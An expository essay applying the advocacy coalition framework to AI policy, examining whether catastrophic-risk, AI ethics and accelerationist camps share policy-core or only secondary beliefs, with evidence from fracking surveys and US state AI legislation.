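# The advocacy coalition framework and belief compatibility in AI policy

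## The advocacy coalition framework and its three layers of belief

The advocacy coalition framework explains conflict over public policy by the beliefs that unite allies. The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created it in the 1980s and first applied it mainly to US energy and environmental policy. An advocacy coalition is a set of actors from inside and outside government who share basic beliefs about one policy field and coordinate over time to influence it. Scholars have since applied the framework to drug policy, education, taxation and domestic violence, and well beyond North America. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) counted 161 applications from 2007 to 2014, with first authors from 25 countries.

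The framework is useful in AI policy because one bill can attract supporters who want it for quite different reasons. Catastrophic-risk advocates, who mainly aim to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, including loss of human control, may lobby alongside AI ethics advocates, who are mainly concerned with discrimination, surveillance, labour and concentrated power in current uses of AI. Under the framework, whether such a partnership would survive a serious quarrel depends on the layer of belief at which the partners agree, a prediction that can be tested against evidence.

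### What Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith set out to explain

Textbooks of the time divided policymaking into stages, from setting the agenda to carrying out a law and evaluating it. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith objected that a list of stages does not identify causes. According to Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also thought policy researchers took too little account of scientific and technical information, studied periods that were too short, and borrowed from economics a picture of rational actors that matched few real people. They wanted to understand "wicked" problems, which Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, describe as involving deep conflicts over goals, important technical disputes and participants from several levels of government.

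The first version of the framework appeared as a journal symposium in 1988. Six case studies, on subjects from Canadian education to American telecommunications, then led to a revision in 1993. Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier (1994), in *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, judged that the cases generally supported the framework, which they had developed themselves. Later criticism came largely from outsiders. Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025), in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, collect eleven more case studies, along with proposals for revising the framework again.

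The framework assumes that policymaking is so complicated that people must specialise to have any influence, and that they do so in policy subsystems. A policy subsystem consists of the actors who regularly try to influence policy on one topic in one territory, such as water policy in California. They include legislators, agency officials and lobbyists, as well as researchers, journalists and judges regularly involved in the topic. Nascent subsystems, which are still forming, follow looser rules. The framework also assumes that actors are boundedly rational, meaning that they pursue goals but cannot process all the information that reaches them, so they rely on their existing beliefs to decide what to notice and trust. As a result, two actors with different beliefs can read the same report and disagree more afterwards.

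Because a subsystem may include hundreds of actors, the framework groups them into coalitions. Weible and Nohrstedt report that studies regularly find between one and five coalitions. The framework treats policies as translations of the winning coalition's beliefs. Researchers should follow a subsystem for ten years or more, since it takes about that long for a decision to show its effects and for people to react and learn from it.

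### Three layers of belief

The framework ranks beliefs by how broadly they apply. Deep-core beliefs are fundamental values and views of the world that apply across policy fields, such as how to weigh liberty against equality, how far to trust government or markets in general, and whose welfare comes first. The left–right scale belongs to this level. According to Sabatier and Weible, these beliefs form largely in childhood, which is why they rarely change.

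Policy-core beliefs are basic positions on one policy field. They concern how serious the problem is and what causes it, whose welfare counts most, and who should decide. People form them by applying deep-core beliefs to the field, but the two do not always match. Many conservatives who generally prefer markets accept a good deal of state intervention against water pollution, because they recognise that markets fail there. The policy core also includes "policy-core policy preferences", which are positions on proposals that affect the whole subsystem and have divided it for some time. Sabatier and Weible give the example of whether to expand or prohibit drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. They suggest that such preferences may be the "stickiest glue" holding a coalition together.

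Secondary beliefs, also called secondary aspects, are views on particular instruments, thresholds, budgets and procedures, and they cover only part of the policy field. Changing one takes less evidence and the consent of fewer people than changing a belief in either of the other two layers.

A dispute over fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock underground, illustrates the layers. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, surveyed organisations involved in the question in the Swiss canton of Neuchâtel in the winter of 2014; 22 of the 41 they approached took part. For policy-core beliefs, they asked each organisation to give a high, medium or low priority to eight aims of gas regulation, including economic efficiency, environmental compatibility, security of supply and social equity. For secondary beliefs, they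 asked about fifteen instruments, from checks on air and water quality and compensation for local communities to a moratorium or a ban. They did not measure deep-core beliefs, which would include a general faith in markets or in the state, or how a person ranks nature against prosperity in any field.

The researchers then calculated how far apart each pair of organisations stood on each layer, with zero for complete agreement, and used a clustering procedure to split the organisations into two groups, once by priorities and once by instruments. The split by priorities separated six organisations on the green and left side from the other sixteen. The split by instruments separated four organisations that opposed a ban from the other eighteen, and none of the four was among the six. So twelve organisations shared the broad priorities of the ban's opponents but sided with the environmentalists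 on restricting fracking, and a comparison of instruments alone would have counted them as the environmentalists' allies.

The same kind of situation arises in AI policy. Imagine a bill that requires developers of large AI models to report serious incidents to a public agency. The reporting deadline and the model size at which the duty applies are secondary matters. Policy-core beliefs concern why the bill is needed, including whether the most serious problem is that people may lose control of future systems or that present systems already treat some people unjustly. They also concern whether companies, national governments or an international body should have final authority. Deep-core beliefs about progress, authority and what is owed to future people underlie these views, and a person would apply them to genetics or nuclear power as well. A catastrophic-risk advocate and an AI ethics advocate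 could agree on every clause of the bill and still disagree about its purpose.

### How the hypotheses on coalitions have fared

If policy-core beliefs are harder to change than secondary ones, allies and opponents in a major controversy over policy-core beliefs should stay much the same for a decade or so. Members of a coalition should agree more on policy-core matters than on secondary ones. An actor under pressure should give up secondary positions before it admits a weakness in its policy core. Actors should also tend to cooperate with others who hold similar beliefs, an expectation researchers call belief homophily.

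Weible and Nohrstedt reviewed studies from the early 1990s to 2004 and found that some coalitions kept their members while others had defections. The difference may depend partly on how bitter the dispute is. In *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (2025), Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues reviewed 45 works on how coalitions coordinate, published by June 2020. They cite Koebele's finding that in collaborative subsystems, where rival coalitions disagree but keep negotiating, actors work together for many reasons besides shared beliefs, and coalition membership changes over time.

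The hypothesis that coalition members agree more on the policy core than on secondary matters has the better record. Ingold and colleagues report that many applications confirm it, relying on a review by Pierce and colleagues and a second by Nohrstedt, Ingold and colleagues (2023), *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*. They also list exceptions, including two from 2021 and 2022 in which members agreed more on secondary matters, and note that such anomalies sometimes come from how a researcher defines or measures the two layers. Some of the confirmations should also be discounted, because a researcher who sorts actors into coalitions by their policy-core beliefs will naturally find that members share those beliefs. A study really tests the hypothesis only if it identifies coalitions in some other way, for instance by who works with whom.

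Belief homophily has broad support, though some studies have found exceptions. Wesche and colleagues cite half a dozen studies in its favour, but also Henry's 2011 study of land-use and transport planning in California, where shared beliefs had no significant influence on who coordinated with whom. In American marine aquaculture, Calanni and colleagues found groups with differing beliefs working together in partnerships set up by legislation. Ingold and colleagues read the literature as showing that similar beliefs predict cooperation better in adversarial subsystems than in collaborative ones. Yet even in the fierce fracking disputes of New York, Colorado and Texas, Weible and colleagues rated shared beliefs as only moderately important. Nobody has yet defined how to distinguish adversarial from collaborative subsystems, so it is easy to invoke this qualification after the fact.

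### The devil shift and the routes to policy change

People remember defeats longer than victories, and they screen out information that does not fit their beliefs. Sabatier and Weible derive the devil shift from these two tendencies. The devil shift is the tendency to see opponents as more hostile and more powerful than they are. It pushes coalition members closer together and makes compromise with the other side harder.

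The devil shift can hold together an alliance with little common ground for a while, since a frightening opponent gives its members a reason to stay. But once the partners disagree on a basic question, each may begin to exaggerate the other's power and malice, as they did with their shared opponent.

The framework divides policies into the same layers as beliefs. It treats a change in a programme's policy core as major and a change in its secondary aspects as minor. At first, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith held that major change requires a shock from outside the subsystem, such as an economic crisis, a swing in public opinion, a new government or a decision in a neighbouring field, but that such a shock is never enough by itself. The framework now recognises four routes to major change.

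- **Outside shocks** remain the first. Actors in the subsystem have little control over them, and less blame attaches to anyone.
- **Shocks inside the subsystem** raise the matter of fault directly. After an oil spill off Santa Barbara at the end of the 1960s, coastal residents and environmental groups who had rarely dealt with one another began to coordinate against further drilling.
- **Policy-oriented learning** is a lasting change in beliefs or strategy that comes from experience or new information. The framework expects learning between opponents to stay mostly at the secondary level. Larsen and colleagues, studying Danish pharmacy policy, found it at the policy-core level as well.
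- **Negotiated agreement** becomes likely in a "hurting stalemate", when both coalitions find the present state of affairs unacceptable and have nowhere else to take their case. A policy broker, an actor who seeks a workable compromise between the coalitions, can help it along.

None of the four routes produces major change unless a coalition exploits the opening, and Weible and Nohrstedt concede that the theory explains little about how coalitions do this. *Policy Change*, a review of 148 policy processes in 67 journal articles from 2007 to 2014, found that researchers often named several main routes for one change. This weakens the scheme as an explanation, because a theory that allows any combination of four causes is hard to refute.

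A related, more specific hypothesis is that the policy core of a government programme will not change much while the coalition that introduced it stays in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes the change.

Any of the routes can confront allies with a policy-core choice they have so far avoided. A disaster or a change of government can do this within weeks.

### Why allies would pay for cooperation

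In 1995, Edella Schlager objected that shared beliefs explain why two groups want the same law, but not why either should commit money, staff time and reputation to winning it together, when a group that does nothing will benefit just as much if others succeed. As Wesche and colleagues summarise her argument, beliefs may influence cooperation but cannot account for it alone, and the framework needed to explain why people who think alike go on to act together.

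Swedish fracking politics shows that actors can agree on a policy without forming a dominant coalition. Nohrstedt and Olofsson found wide agreement against expanding fracking, but the actors who agreed formed only scattered clusters.

Weible and Nohrstedt set out the framework's later answer, which has three parts. First, similar beliefs make cooperation easier, because allies need less time to understand one another and reach terms. Second, cooperation comes in degrees. An actor may only share information or adjust its own behaviour towards a common goal, which takes little effort, or it may plan jointly with others. Third, in bitter conflicts the devil shift leads coalition members to overestimate the threat from their opponents, and so to overestimate the harm of doing nothing.

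This is only a partial answer. It makes joining easier and abstaining seem riskier, but a group that fears its opponents can still leave the work to others. Schlager proposed regular meetings, penalties for defectors, and more say for the members who contribute most, but Wesche and colleagues find limited evidence for these remedies. They find more evidence that resources matter. Of the studies they reviewed that examined access to money, expertise or powerful people, all but one concluded that it helps explain who coordinates, though other factors had more influence. Scarcity discourages coordination, and a group short of funds may quit a coalition to focus on its own needs.

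Recent work adds further motives. Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, propose a category of "material beliefs" for actors driven by self-interest. *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* argues that the framework also lacks an independent place for emotion. This omission may matter most in morally charged disputes that touch people's identity.

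Allies who agree only on policy instruments lack a common understanding of the problem, so they must bargain over each new measure from the beginning. They can still cooperate loosely in ways that take little effort, and a common enemy can still unite them, but both the cooperation and the unity can disappear quickly.

### The prediction for partners who share only secondary beliefs

Sabatier and Weible illustrate agreement on secondary beliefs with the Lake Tahoe Basin, on the border of California and Nevada. People there disagree about whether to develop land or preserve it, which is a policy-core matter. Both sides might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. Suppose they campaign for that restriction together, and the authorities then have to decide whether to allow building on the flat land. Under the framework's hypothesis, actors give up secondary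 positions before they yield on their policy core, so each side would let the alliance end before it changed its position on development.

A secondary-only partner is a group that backs some of the same measures but differs on policy-core beliefs. The framework implies that ties to such partners should fail once someone must decide a policy-core dispute, while ties between actors who share policy-core beliefs should survive a quarrel over thresholds or deadlines.

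The words "must decide" matter because partners can differ on fundamentals for years in silence if no bill, court case or election makes them choose. When a partnership fails, the former partners stop drafting, lobbying and planning together, but they do not necessarily start to oppose each other everywhere. They may both continue to support the slope rule separately.

Direct evidence for the prediction is slight. In Denmark, Larsen and colleagues found that members at the centre of a coalition were more likely to stay loyal, while those at the edge might join another coalition if that gave them more influence. Nohrstedt suggested that this is because shared policy-core beliefs bind the central members, while mainly secondary beliefs bind those at the edge. Wesche and colleagues rightly present this as only a possible explanation. California's dispute over marine protected areas points to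 a milder outcome. Commercial and recreational fishers united against the protected areas but disagreed about what had caused the problem. The coalition as a whole remained, but Sabatier and Weible report a split inside it, with each camp coordinating in its own pattern.

Some findings go against it. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2017), an overview from the International Public Policy Association, says it is unclear whether a coalition needs shared core beliefs or can form on secondary ones. In Neuchâtel, the four organisations against a ban had the densest cooperation of any group, with 58 per cent of possible ties, although their broad priorities did not set them apart from the twelve that favoured restrictions. Ingold and colleagues take such results as a sign that secondary beliefs can shape cooperation at least as much as policy-core beliefs do while a subsystem is still forming.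 With only four organisations, however, 58 per cent is seven ties out of twelve. The result also depends on treating a ban as a secondary matter. By Sabatier and Weible's definition, a choice between permitting and prohibiting an entire industry looks much more like a policy-core preference. If so, the four shared a policy-core belief, and their cooperation fits the framework.

That ambiguity could make the prediction worthless, because anyone could wait for an alliance to break, say the dispute was about the policy core, and never be wrong. Researchers have to assign beliefs to layers beforehand, based on what the partners said and did while they were still on good terms. If the partners then take opposite sides on a policy-core decision but keep drafting and lobbying together, that counts against the framework.

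## Deciding whether AI policy is one subsystem

An analyst has to decide which policy field two partners' beliefs concern before assigning those beliefs to layers, because the same opinion can be basic to one field and marginal in another. The framework defines a subsystem by topic and territory, and any study also needs a period. All three are debatable for AI, and a careless choice can determine which alliances a study will find.

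### Topic, territory and period

A study could cover AI in general or only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. A study of AI in general includes insurers, employers, police forces and civil rights groups, and AI ethics advocates are among its main actors. It also groups actors who have little to do with one another. An insurer that opposes a rule on algorithmic pricing may have no opinion on loss of human control over AI, yet a broad study could place it in a coalition with a model developer because both oppose regulation.

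A study of frontier models alone emphasises catastrophic-risk advocates, developers and security officials, and leaves out many AI ethics advocates, whose main work concerns hiring, welfare benefits or policing. The ethics advocates who do work on frontier rules probably agree with catastrophic-risk advocates more than other ethics advocates do, so the two camps will look more compatible than they are. This is the more serious error for anyone looking for secondary-only partners. The best remedy is to keep the topic narrow but include every organisation that regularly tries to influence frontier rules, whatever its main concern.

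Ingold and colleagues describe the usual way to draw up such a list. The researcher starts with the bodies that have formal authority over the issue, adds those that took part in decisions, and then asks a few experts who is missing. A new field has few past decisions to search, so they advise relying more on the experts and letting the surveyed organisations name others.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which analyses AI governance in North Carolina, instead draws the boundary around the set of instruments that govern a class of AI systems. Anyone can check which rules belong to such a set. But this method can't identify a subsystem where advocates are still campaigning for a first rule.

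The choice of territory matters just as much. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes American national policy as largely stalled, while many states have set up committees to study AI and propose rules. An analyst who studies only Congress will therefore miss this activity. A study of a single state, however, misses organisations that follow one plan to lobby in many states.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the United States, the European Union and China all speak of safety, risk and accountability but have incompatible regulatory frameworks, because each has a different understanding of AI as something to govern. An American and a Chinese official who both endorse "AI safety" may therefore not share a belief, which makes comparisons between countries difficult. A safer approach is to start within one jurisdiction, as *The Dragon's Global AI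 Dream* (2025) does with Chinese companies and civic groups, and as Lake's master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?* (2026), does with the EU's AI Act.

Weible and Nohrstedt recommend a ten-year study period, which is now possible for AI in general, but public conflict over frontier models goes back only to about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A study covering only the years since then would observe allies in their first campaigns, before a serious disagreement has tested their alliance. Starting in 2016 doesn't solve this, because many of the organisations did not exist then.

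### Three signs of a nascent subsystem

Ingold and colleagues treat a subsystem's maturity as a matter of degree rather than age. They give three signs that a subsystem is nascent:

- **The issue is new to the political agenda.** It may have arrived from outside, people may have come to see an old issue differently, or a dissatisfied minority may have split off from an older subsystem.
- **No policy exists yet,** or at most a single, very recent one.
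- **Jurisdiction is unclear.** Nobody has settled which level of government, or which territory, should deal with the issue.

In 2019, AI policy in the United States showed all three. The Senate formed its AI caucus that year, two years after the House. Idaho passed a narrow law on software that assesses defendants before trial, and Illinois passed one on AI analysis of job interviews. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe AI in this period as an issue without settled coalitions, clear problem definitions or an obvious institutional home.

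AI policy was no longer a new issue by 2023, but many people had come to see it differently. *Game changer*, a study of that year's congressional testimony and AI manifestos, found sharp divisions among several pro-technology and pro-rights groups. Policies were still scarce. State legislatures considered more than 150 bills between 2019 and 2022, but Jacobson and colleagues counted only five enacted measures that regulated the use of AI. Jurisdiction was unsettled in the United States but clearer in Europe, because the EU was working on the AI Act that it adopted in 2024.

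In late 2026 the evidence that AI policy is a mature subsystem is mixed. American states went from one AI law in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya*. Ingold and colleagues regard experience with policy change as a mark of maturity, and Colorado gained some when it replaced its AI Act in May 2026. But Congress has not enacted federal preemption, which would override or block state laws on the same subject, so jurisdiction is as unsettled as it was in 2019. The 131 laws also cover AI of every kind, so they don't show that policy on frontier models is equally mature. An analyst studying only frontier models should count only the rules that apply to them.

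### What three Swiss surveys found

If AI policy is still partly nascent, it matters how allies behave in other young fields. Ingold and colleagues expected that actors in such fields would not hold coherent beliefs, that secondary beliefs would shape coordination at least as much as policy-core beliefs, and that ties between groups with different beliefs could be as dense as ties within each group. They tested this on fracking in Neuchâtel and on two national issues, food waste and antimicrobial resistance.

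In all three cases they split the organisations into two groups, once by priorities (policy core) and once by instruments (secondary). They used k-means clustering, which places each organisation in the group whose average position is closest to its own. Then they calculated density, the share of possible ties that exist.

| Case and survey year | Organisations that answered | Density within the two policy-core groups | Density within the two secondary groups |
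|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking, 2014 | 22 of 41 | 0.34 and 0.27 | 0.30 and 0.58 |
| Food waste, 2022 | 47 of 66 | 0.29 and 0.17 | 0.20 and 0.30 |
| Antimicrobial resistance, 2022 | 37 of 59 | 0.19 and 0.14 | 0.16 and 0.35 |

Membership of the two kinds of group overlapped poorly in all three cases, which supports the expectation about incoherent beliefs. The evidence on coordination is less clear. Ingold and colleagues say in their results that the food waste case does not support the expectation about secondary beliefs, but in their discussion they cite the same case as confirming it.

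Weighting each density by the number of possible ties in its group gives about 27 per cent within the policy-core groups on food waste and 26 per cent within the secondary groups. These nearly equal figures are consistent with the claim that secondary beliefs matter "at least as much", but not with the stronger claim, also made in the discussion, that they matter more.

The same calculation weakens the stronger claim in the other two cases. For fracking, it gives 33 per cent within the policy-core groups and 31 per cent within the secondary groups. For antimicrobial resistance, the figures are 19 and 16 per cent. The high densities of 0.58 and 0.35 come from groups of four and five organisations. In every case, organisations with similar priorities also had more ties with one another than with the other group, though the difference on food waste was small (27 against 23 per cent).

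Some groups nonetheless had many ties to each other. In the fracking case, the organisations that favoured restrictions reported 36 per cent of possible ties to the four that opposed a ban, compared with 30 per cent among themselves. But two of those four were the federal offices for energy and topography, which anyone trying to influence gas drilling has reason to contact. The fracking survey also asked about information exchange, which does not necessarily imply an alliance, whereas the later surveys asked about collaboration.

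The surveys are also limited as a guide to AI because neither the food waste case nor the antimicrobial resistance case shows what happens to allies who disagree deeply about the purpose of a policy. In both cases, the two policy-core groups had very similar priorities, and the procedure separated them because the researchers had asked for two groups.

### How young fields settle

Garic and Leifeld (2025), in *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, repeat a common view that a subsystem becomes stable when people in different venues begin to connect the same problems with the same instruments. German AI policy moved some way towards this between November 2017 and November 2019. Politicians, interest groups and experts stressed much the same problems in newspapers, in parliament and in a government consultation, with technology, commerce and education prominent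 in all three. The instruments they discussed differed more between venues. Newspaper debate centred on regulation and on action by companies themselves, while parliamentary debate centred on investment and on information and education.

After the government adopted a national AI strategy in late 2018, the debates on AI in newspapers and parliament became more alike, mainly because regulation gained importance in both. People had started to discuss the same options, but this does not show that they agreed on them or worked together. The consultation took place only once, so it cannot show any change, and two years is too short a period to tell whether a lasting subsystem was forming.

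Garic and Leifeld's own case, the British response to COVID-19, went further and much faster. They coded newspaper statements from two weeks in March 2020 and about three weeks that autumn, up to the second national lockdown, and used them to build a three-stage model. In "problem discovery", most actors search for solutions together and support one another's proposals across party lines, while some interest groups at the edge defend their own industries. In "differentiation", the large group splits over which solutions work best and what they cost. In "consolidation", the fragments join compatible interests to form two opposing coalitions.

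The sequence looks plausible for AI, where broad concern came first and disputes over remedies followed. But the model comes from one emergency and needs testing elsewhere. Garic and Leifeld also coded policy-core and secondary beliefs together, so their data cannot show which type of belief broke up the early agreement.

The closest evidence on how early agreement about AI forms and weakens comes from American state legislatures. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. About 65 per cent wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 per cent called its social and ethical risks a major concern. But the parties disagreed about how to regulate, with 67 per cent of Democrats and only 38 per cent of Republicans favouring formal government regulation.

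Jacobson and colleagues then followed legislation in four cases. Idaho's 2019 bill on pretrial software was heavily influenced by the American Bail Coalition, a trade body for bail insurers, whose business would shrink if courts released more defendants without bail. Supporters at first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the sponsor dropped the requirement that the tools be free from bias but kept public access to information about them. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill, and the bill passed unanimously.

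Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". Advocates choose the existing policy field where their goal has the best chance, or try to create a new one, by changing how they describe the problem, which tools they propose and whom they recruit. In Idaho they presented the bill as a matter of how government uses technology, which kept it out of the usual party conflict over crime. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, with insurers on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, a bill on facial recognition covered schools as well as the police and won some Republican support, although it imposed stronger controls.

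Such agreement can weaken easily, as it did in Illinois. In 2019, both parties there supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. A small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on mild measures was often a "pseudo-consensus", because Republicans could see these measures as a way to avoid stricter rules, while Democrats could see them as a first step towards such rules.

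They conclude that the parties have fewer chances to cooperate as AI has become tied to issues that one party or the other claims as its own and as lobbying has become better organised. Their survey and cases stop in 2022, so they rely on other evidence for later years, such as polls and changes in federal policy. About 2 per cent of the legislators answered the survey, none of them from California or Texas, and the cases include only bills that passed. Party membership is also a poor proxy for coalition membership. The bail insurers in Idaho found Republican allies for regulating AI, but their commercial interest lay in opposing bail reform.

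### What nascency does to the central prediction

In a young field, early cooperation is weak evidence of whether ties between partners who share only secondary beliefs will outlast a dispute over policy-core beliefs. Allies may not yet know what the others believe or have worked out their own positions, and they may have chosen one another for other reasons. Ingold, Fischer and Cairney (2017), in *Drivers for Policy Agreement in Nascent Subsystems*, compared fracking policy in Switzerland and the United Kingdom and found that actors dealing with new issues relied strongly on former contacts rather than on shared ideology or leadership.

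Suppose a catastrophic-risk group and a civil rights group drafted an AI bill together in 2023. They might have done so because they share policy-core beliefs, because they agreed on one reporting rule, or because their staff knew each other from an earlier privacy campaign. Their cooperation fits all three explanations, so it is weak evidence that the alliance will last.

An alliance's early breakup is weak evidence of a policy-core dispute too, since early alliances may be unstable in general. Partners' beliefs can also change while a field is young, so two groups that at first shared only secondary beliefs may come to agree on the basic problem.

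The framework's defenders can also use nascency as an excuse, attributing the survival of any unlikely alliance to the youth of the subsystem. To prevent this, an analyst should judge the subsystem's maturity before checking whether the alliance survived, and should name the date or event after which the ordinary prediction applies and youth no longer excuses its failure. For frontier models in the United States, a sensible choice would be the first binding decision on a matter that divides the partners' policy cores, such as who has final authority over developers.

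### The case that AI policy is maturing, or is several subsystems

Some evidence suggests that these allowances no longer apply to AI policy. States have passed many laws, Colorado has replaced one of the most prominent, and Jacobson and colleagues describe partisan divisions that appear to be hardening. Two opposing camps formed over COVID-19 policy in Britain within about eight months, so a field does not need ten years to settle. If so, cooperation in 2026 is better evidence of shared policy-core beliefs than cooperation in 2019, because partners have had more time and occasions to discover their differences. That seems right for laws on hiring or facial recognition, but it is less convincing for frontier models, where the dispute is newer and the division of authority between Congress and the states remains unsettled.

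The other objection is that "AI policy" is a label for several subsystems. Two hearings in Colorado support this objection, because they drew different opponents. At the 2021 hearing, the opponents were insurance associations, chambers of commerce and insurance agents. In 2022, the two witnesses against the facial recognition bill came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition. If AI policy had been one subsystem, some of the same opponents should have appeared at both hearings. By itself this is thin evidence, since two hearings in one state are a small sample and lobbying has since become more coordinated. A better test would follow organisations across many AI bills to see whether the same ones keep returning and whether they plan together when they do.

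Until someone carries out that test, it is most defensible to treat AI in insurance, policing or hiring as part of the older subsystems for those subjects, and policy on frontier models as a young subsystem that overlaps with them. On this view, many AI ethics advocates belong to more than one subsystem. A civil rights group could break with a catastrophic-risk group over who should control frontier models and still work with it on police surveillance, so anyone who claims that an alliance has ended must specify in which subsystem.

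## Coding the deep-core beliefs that divide the camps

Deep-core beliefs are the hardest to observe, because lobbyists talk about bills and seldom about their view of the world. Suppose a coder infers these beliefs from policy positions, marking every supporter of a pause in AI development as "cautious about technology" and every opponent as "trusting markets". The study will then find that deep-core beliefs predict policy positions perfectly, because the coder entered the same information twice.

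### Questions that are not policy positions in disguise

A deep-core question should still make sense if someone replaces AI with nuclear power or genetics. "Is a new technology good until someone shows that it does harm?" passes this test, but "Should the government license large AI models?" does not. Two people who support the same AI bill should also be able to answer the question differently, since otherwise it only measures support for the bill. Finally, the question should make people choose between concerns. Nearly everyone thinks that human extinction and racial discrimination are bad, so asking about each separately will show no difference between the camps.

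It also helps to mark what kind of claim a passage makes. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) sorts the premises of an argument into five kinds: facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, moral evaluations and definitions. For example, "increasing police patrols will reduce crime" is a causal claim, while "public safety is more important than privacy" is an evaluation. Under the framework, a forecast of AI capabilities belongs to the policy core rather than the deep core, because it concerns how serious the problem is in one field. A causal claim can belong to the deep core if the speaker applies it to technology in general.

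Five questions meet these conditions:

1. When the two conflict, how much should the welfare of future people count against injustice to people alive today?
2. Does the actor generally trust markets or the state to deal with a danger, or neither?
3. Is a new technology good until someone shows that it does harm?
4. What counts as evidence of a harm that nobody has yet seen?
5. Can people usually foresee and control what they design, or do complex systems behave in ways their designers cannot anticipate?

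Coders can best answer these questions from books, manifestos and long interviews in which the actor isn't arguing about a particular bill. They also need a "not stated" option, which they should expect to use often.

### How the three camps answer

The table gives the most typical answers as starting points. A coder should replace them with what a given organisation has written.

| Question | Catastrophic-risk advocates | AI ethics advocates | Accelerationists |
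|---|---|---|---|
| Future people or present injustice | Many give future people great weight; others argue only from the danger to people now alive | Present injustice comes first | Growth serves both, and delay costs lives now |
| Markets or the state | Divided | Wary of large companies, and of states that monitor or punish people | Markets |
| Technology good by default | Often yes, with advanced AI as the exception | No; it depends on who controls it and who bears the cost | Yes |
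| Evidence of an unseen harm | Theory, trends and early warning signs | Harm already done to identifiable people | Little short of a scientific test |
| Control by designers | Doubtful for advanced AI | People build these systems and should answer for them | Yes |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the most pessimistic catastrophic-risk advocates. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, and that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. That prospect can alarm readers who have no special concern for distant generations. Yudkowsky has welcomed most other advanced technology for decades, so coding him as hostile to technology would be wrong.

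The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy shares the fear but has less faith in remedies. In the interview that Truong and colleagues analysed, he says that a pause until safety is provable would be necessary but not feasible, and that regulation does little against systems that improve themselves. He also worries about extreme suffering and about people losing their sense of purpose, even if humanity survives.

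*How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, an essay by the legal scholar Boine, gives the clearest account of what this camp accepts as evidence. She describes a community that reasons by analogy with nuclear weapons and expects AI capability to grow predictably with training data, model size and the computing power used in training. Most of the community shares this expectation with the companies it monitors.

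According to Boine, AI ethics advocates usually use "AI" to mean software that classifies people or predicts their behaviour, and they learned what it does from a series of scandals that began around 2016. In the Netherlands, the tax authority's fraud-detection software wrongly flagged thousands of families, mostly with dual nationality, as benefit cheats and left many in debt. Because a state agency was responsible, "trusts the state over markets" is a poor code for this camp.

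Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), starts from labour and power. According to TIME, her institute studies how the AI industry depends on badly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, and Gebru regards the image of a sentient machine as part of an effort to hide these workers. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) criticizes Big Tech's hype. Boine cites it for the argument that companies try to raise their value by pretending to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as competent as a person at all tasks.

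This camp therefore includes both people who object to AI because it doesn't work as advertised and people who object because it works too well. For example, facial recognition that never made a mistake would satisfy a critic of biased software but still alarm an opponent of surveillance.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote the best-known accelerationist text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. In the version on the website of his firm, a16z, he declares that growth is progress and that technology is its spearhead. Fortune (2023) reported that he dismissed the idea that technology takes jobs or damages the environment. But he also appeals to the welfare of people now alive. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reports that he expects AI to prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and so believes that slowing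 it down would cause deaths. The firm was still circulating these ideas on 1 January 2026, when it reposted a conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto and how technology can support marginalised communities.

Andreessen applies a stricter standard of evidence to AI's harms than to its benefits. In an interview reported in June 2023, he called fears about AI "ascientific" (Fortune, 2023), but nobody has seen the cures he forecasts either. A coder should ask what an actor accepts as evidence of both unseen benefits and unseen harms.

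People in this camp also argue from different beliefs. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start the effective accelerationism movement, argues largely from thermodynamics and the growth of civilisation's energy use, while Andreessen argues mainly from human prosperity. They may want the same policies, but their reasons would lead them to disagree if faster AI development stopped making people better off.

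### Values or forecasts?

The camps may disagree about AI because they want different things, or because they want much the same things but expect different results from the technology. If the second explanation is right, people with the same expectations should agree on what to do about AI, whatever their camp.

The most detailed evidence comes from Truong and colleagues, who analysed transcripts of 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, from 2018 to April 2025. Two language models worked separately, and a third compared and merged their results. The models summarised what each guest had said about AI, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, adding any unstated premises the conclusion needed. This produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, each marked optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

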